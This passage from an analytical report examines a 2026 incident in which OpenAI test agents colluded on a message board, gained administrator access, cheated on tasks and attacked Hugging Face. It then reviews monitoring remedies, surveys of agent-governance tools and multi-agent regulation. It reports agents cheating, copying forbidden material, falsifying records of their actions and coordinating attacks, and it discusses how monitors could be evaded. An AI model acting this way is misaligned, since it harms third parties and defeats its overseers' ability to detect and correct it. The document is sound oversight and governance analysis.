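| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
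| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July linked its agents to the attack |

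Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and both happened. On 27 June the sensor worked and responders understood much of what it showed, but nobody used the actuator.

The July repair addressed a route to cheating, but agents still faced tasks they couldn't solve and still had a reason to cheat. By 8 July they had a new message board.

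Hugging Face detected the attack first, using a system in which language models sort through security data, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. An alert triggered by activity that was not part of the attack eventually led OpenAI to the agents, so OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if they had stopped on 13 July.

OpenAI's correction came nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first noticed the message board. The agents moved faster. The new board attracted 53 agents and 1,188 messages in its first three hours, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the main phase joined the attack. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them, so part of the slowdown was probably luck.

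Training also created a slower feedback loop, in which some agents had cheated and been rewarded for it. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed that increase.

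### What the remedies cost

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had tuned the monitors with hindsight and ran them on transcripts from agents that had never had to deal with them, which is the kind of evidence Lucas warned about. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

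A new rule for staff may matter more. When the most severe alerts arrive, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it was necessary to stop it. The new default will stop some harmless work, and OpenAI reports that its overall response has added significant cost and delay to its research.

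Regulators can also measure outcomes instead of signs of good behaviour, as the retailer already does with its audits against bank records. But outcomes arrive late, and some harms are too large to learn from afterwards, so measuring outcomes suits frequent small losses, such as wrong refunds, better than rare break-ins.

Independent sensors are harder for agents to anticipate. Hugging Face served as one by accident, but its warning took days to reach the right people. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data, and the companies made the connection on 20 July after comparing stolen credentials. An agreed channel for such comparisons would save time, but each company would have to reveal details of its security to the other.

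Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attack data for the defenders because the models' guardrails couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours.

Varying the audits makes them harder to game. Suppose the retailer has ten checks and runs two at random each week. A trick that only one check would reveal has a 20% chance of discovery in any week and a 59% chance within four weeks. If the retailer always ran the same two, agents could evade both indefinitely. However, recorded violations may rise in some weeks because a stricter check came up, so the retailer should also run one small, unchanging check every week to show the trend.

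Keeping oversight signals out of training is the hardest remedy to stick to. Machine-learning researchers already hold back test data because a model's score on its training data is a poor measure of its ability, and monitors need the same protection. In July, agents tried to falsify records of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone logged that reasoning. If training had punished incriminating reasoning, agents might have learned to leave it out and cheat anyway.

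To keep a monitor reliable, developers have to watch agents misbehave without using that evidence directly to correct them. OpenAI plans to reward good conduct during training and to monitor agents' reasoning in the same runs. If it used one signal for both purposes, training would gradually make that signal less reliable as an alarm. Developers can use a monitor's findings to fix a faulty task, but if they keep choosing the model that triggers the fewest alarms, they are still optimising against the monitor.

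OpenAI also wants to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken and stopping. This addresses the motive for the July attack, but an agent could earn the reward by calling a hard but solvable task impossible. Graders can catch this only if they know which tasks are impossible. For the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI knows only that its models have never succeeded.

### Who watches the watcher?

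Even if every regulator needs an observer and every observer needs another, the chain can be short in practice because each level has less to check. The retailer's monitor might read 40,000 actions an hour, an auditor might test the monitor with 40 planted errors a week, and an outside firm might review the auditor once a year. The chain should also end in evidence that nobody in it controls, such as bank records, or with people harmed when it fails, such as customers with a right of appeal.

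The METR and Redwood investigation shows how hard independence is to achieve. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A different model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

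OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which would exclude every warning before the attack. Their own account gives a formal start date of 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation. They therefore examined the agents independently but not the regulator, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

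METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR is asking for permission to run the models involved and study their training data. Either would help explain why the agents behaved as they did, but companies would have to give outsiders access to some of their most valuable secrets and to models they have withheld as dangerous.

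## How far are deployed agent systems governed this way?

Investigators have examined the July 2026 attack in detail, but one company's failure reveals little about how other companies govern their agents. Telukunta and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out, with three surveys published alongside their CASE framework in August 2026. They used only public sources and sorted their findings into the framework's four layers: control of a single agent, interactions among agents, supervision by people, and operation of the whole fleet.

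### The record of failures

For the first survey, Telukunta and colleagues screened 363 candidate cases from incident databases, company postmortems and researchers' disclosures, and kept 62. Each case had to involve a system that planned and carried out several steps with software tools, and the account had to explain how the failure happened. Language models extracted the details of each case, a program assigned the layers using fixed rules, and the first author settled disagreements.

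| Layer | Failures assigned to it | Failures in which it played any part |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a single agent | 52 | 53 |
| Interactions among agents | 7 | 17 |
| Supervision by people | 2 | 43 |
| Operation of the fleet | 1 | 49 |

By this count, 51 of the 62 failures involved more than one layer.

The first column assigns each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Better control of o3 could have prevented the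 invention, so the rule would probably assign this failure to the single agent, even though a shared file spread it. The figure of 52 therefore means that, in the coders' judgment, better control of one agent could have stopped most of these failures, not that most of them involved only one agent.

The second column is less reliable. Telukunta and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two differently worded prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 gave a kappa of 0.83, but two prompts to the same model are hardly independent coders. Claude and an OpenAI model reached 0.64. Most of their disagreements were about whether a case involved an agent at all, and settling them raised the number of failures from 50 to 62. Both kappas also count agreement about which candidates to exclude, and most of the 363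 candidates were excluded.

The two models hardly agreed on which additional layers had played a part. Their average overlap was 0.173, on a scale where 1 means identical lists and 0 means nothing in common. The figure of 51 depends on these labels. "At least one additional layer" is also an easy condition to meet, because a better monitor or a more attentive person might have caught almost any failure.

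The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 71 to 90% for the share of failures that involved several layers. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and these failures weren't sampled at random. They became public because someone noticed them and chose to describe them. Descriptions in the single-agent group most often concern hidden instructions and other attacks on the model, which security researchers look for and publish. A failure that is harder to notice, such as an agent underpaying customers for a year, is less likely to appear in any database.

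### What companies can buy, and what they report

The second survey covered 22 products for running agents. The table shows how many had full coverage of each layer, meaning their documentation described at least one relevant mechanism in operational detail.

| Type of product | Single agent | Interactions | Supervision | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and gateways (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
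| Monitoring and evaluation (9) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Software that runs and coordinates agents (7) | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| All products (22) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Three products (Fiddler AI, Orq.ai and Invariant Labs) partially covered interactions. Full coverage required only one well-described mechanism, so the column of zeros is striking.

The categories exaggerate the gap somewhat. A spending cap on each agent counts as control of a single agent, though it would also slow a cascade. One of the eight mechanisms counted as controlling interactions is a policy of using different models, which a company adopts rather than buys. The paper reports no second coding for this survey or the next, so how far another coder would have agreed is unknown.

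For the third survey, Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 companies' deployments from case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. None documented any mechanism for governing interactions. The paper also places all 35 in the lowest band of its maturity scale, but this adds little, because the overall score is

0.6 × the lowest layer score + 0.4 × the average of all four

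and the lowest band ends at 0.25. A company with a zero for interactions would have to average at least 0.83 out of 1 on the other three layers to leave that band. Most of the companies scored 0.25 on each.

The survey's scoring treated undocumented practices as absent. This favours the hypothesis of Telukunta and colleagues, who had predicted low scores, although they suggest it might bias the survey against them. They are right to call the scores lower bounds later, because companies have good reasons not to publish their defences, and a case study meant to impress customers may not mention circuit breakers.

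Some of these companies may also have few interactions between agents to govern. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* draws on conversations in 2026 with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. These firms rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding tools that start several workers at once. In customer service, one agent might pass a query to a specialist, but often only one of them was active at a time. The firms were not a representative sample, but the conversations suggest that companies sometimes lack a control because they don't need it. Telukunta and colleagues accept that low demand may explain the lack of both products and reported practice. They reply that interactions already played a part in 27% of failures, but 10 of those 17 cases rest on the labels the two models could hardly agree on.

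Two of the predictions that Telukunta and colleagues say they recorded before coding were wrong. They expected a material share of failures to fall under interactions or human supervision, but only 9 of 62 did. They also expected supervision to be the weakest layer in most deployments, but interactions scored lowest or joint lowest in all 35. They deserve credit for reporting both errors, though the scoring rule may have contributed to the second.

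Product documentation seldom describes a way to monitor how agents affect one another, and companies that write about their agents don't describe one either. Both findings hold up reasonably well, and anyone can check them against public pages. The surveys can't establish how many companies have such controls in private, how many need them, or what share of all agent failures cross several layers.

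### When the other agent belongs to someone else

Even a company with excellent controls loses part of the feedback loop when its agents deal with another company's agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* examines this problem. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it in August 2026 under the name of the AI Safety Institute, and funded Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write it. The report offers a selection of possible controls, mostly from existing research and standards, and makes no policy recommendations.

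Its three tiers depend on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The last column below is partly inference, because the report leaves legal liability to lawyers.

| Tier | Who can sense trouble | Who can act, and how | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | That organisation, if it joins up its agents' logs | The same organisation, for example by testing the agents together or shutting them all down | The organisation, ideally through a named owner for each agent |
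| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation on its own side, and a shared platform that watches the traffic between them | Each organisation on its own agents, and the platform by delaying deals or suspending participants | Whoever the agreement makes liable, if the records show whose agent did what |
| Open environment: no common authority | Each organisation on its own side only | Each organisation, by restricting or withdrawing its own agents | The other agent's owner, if anyone can find one |

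A company can easily misjudge its tier. The refund fleet leaves the first tier as soon as a customer's agent types into the retailer's chat window, and the retailer may not notice. It can ask agents to identify themselves but can't force them to, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests websites use to exclude software.

One of the report's examples shows how the loop breaks. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. While the agent negotiates with suppliers' agents, someone at the company realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

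The buyer noticed the mistake and issued a correction, but it never reached the agent, and the seller saw an ordinary order. Before the deal, a new limit could have taken effect within seconds. Afterwards, the buyer couldn't cancel alone and had to use the marketplace's dispute process, which works at human speed. The best time for a control is therefore just before the commitment. The buyer's agent could check its current limit again, and both agents could restate the terms for their owners to review. The marketplace could also add a cooling-off period, but this would delay every sale, and nobody regrets the great majority of them.

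Agents can use the same form but interpret its terms differently. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a refund when a courier's agent marks a kettle as "received". If the courier means that a driver has collected the parcel, but the retailer means that its warehouse has inspected the contents, the retailer can end up paying a refund for an empty box even though both agents followed their instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that firms agree on definitions and test their agents together before relying on them.

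### Working out who is responsible

In the purchasing example, the buyer's own access system caused the error, so responsibility is fairly clear. In other cases, assigning responsibility requires both firms' records, and these may conflict. For example, the retailer's log might show a message from the courier's agent that, according to the courier's log, the agent never sent.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that each firm cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signature shows that the firm vouched for the entry at the time, which makes it harder for the firm to change its account later, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true. The firms also need a common way to identify agents and their owners, or a complete log may still lead to an agent that nobody admits to owning.

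Some harms have no single culprit, even when the records are perfect. In another of the report's scenarios, thousands of shopping agents switch to the same seller after a small price cut. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. Each agent has done what its owner wanted. A marketplace could detect the pattern and slow the switching, but compensating a seller for the disruption would require a rule the participants had accepted beforehand.

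A platform with that much power needs some oversight itself. For circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, the report proposes that the platform hide the trigger conditions so that agents can't game them. That is sensible after China's experience with published limits, but participants then can't check whether the platform applied its rule fairly. Letting an outside auditor see the conditions would help to check for fairness while keeping them hidden from agents.

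In an open environment, a firm has two main options. It can give its agent a narrow job, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, and few powers, so that a hostile counterparty gains little by fooling it. Or it can let a more capable agent deal with others that follow the same voluntary standards. Payment companies have begun to build parts of the second option. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase, but it doesn't show whether the agent bought the right thing.

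### Problems that no single firm can solve

Identity is the most basic of these problems. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers traced them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Bans and bad reputations have little effect if an owner can replace a banned agent with a new one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that technical standards for verifiable credentials already exist, but that agents lack a widely trusted issuer. Websites once had a similar problem, which the free certificate service Let's Encrypt largely solved. There must also be a way to take credentials away from agents. Credentials that expire quickly work for short tasks but are awkward for an agent that runs for months.

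Stopping a failure that crosses several platforms is even harder. If a poisoned tool spreads through a public registry, the registry can remove it, but copies may keep running at hundreds of firms. The registry, the marketplaces and the identity providers would have to act together, but they have no agreed forum for doing so. It's also unclear who would be liable for business lost during a halt that proved unnecessary.

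Firms also do not disclose most of their failures. The databases behind the CASE survey contain mainly incidents that were already public, while firms find subtler failures internally and have little reason to publish them. A confidential reporting scheme could help firms learn from near misses, but someone would have to run it and persuade competitors to take part.

Joint testing is similarly difficult because a retailer can't put a supplier's agent in its own test environment without the supplier's help. Instead, it has to build a stand-in and guess how the real agent behaves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests shared test environments where each firm enters its own agent. Researchers are developing these, but a firm that enters its real negotiating agent may reveal its tactics to the other side.

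The report has less evidence for its more distant warnings. It warns, for example, that agents could gradually take control of registries and reputation systems, but acknowledges that nobody has observed this at scale. The gaps in identity and incident reporting, by contrast, already affect agents in use.

### What official guidance asks for

Singapore has issued guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the framework, and the digital minister announced it on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's own statement, describes it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly, with both technical and non-technical measures. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four parts:

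- assessing and limiting risks before deployment
- making people meaningfully accountable
- putting technical controls and processes in place
- enabling users to act responsibly.

Limiting risks in advance is open-loop control, so a feedback loop would have to come mainly from the technical controls and the people accountable for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classes the framework as guidance for single agents, but also cites it for two practices that matter when agents interact: tagging data with its origin so that investigators can trace a compromise from agent to agent, and mapping which data cross legal and organisational borders.

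Compliance with Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary. Organisations nevertheless remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and the framework covers agents they obtain from others as well as those they build, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A retailer therefore can't treat an agent it buys as solely the vendor's concern. But that principle doesn't settle how two firms should share a loss that both their agents helped to cause. IMDA has revised the framework once, on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

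In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads an initiative on standards for agents. According to Telukunta and colleagues, the initiative identifies three defining difficulties: people can't follow agents' decision chains, behaviour emerges from interactions among agents, and people can't practically oversee agents in real time without assistance. This diagnosis matches much of the research, but to test its agents, a company would need a standard that specifies what to measure and when to intervene.

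The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a feedback loop. It requires both human oversight (Article 14) and post-market monitoring (Article 72) of high-risk systems. The provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. If it doesn't, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and suspend its use if it finds certain serious risks. This loop has a sensor, a standard for comparison and an actuator, but it may run over weeks or months, so it can't replace controls that act within seconds.

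Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The CASE surveys found almost no tools for this layer. A provider can study such interactions in its own records and its customers' data, but when the other agent belongs to a different firm, that firm usually holds the rest of the evidence.
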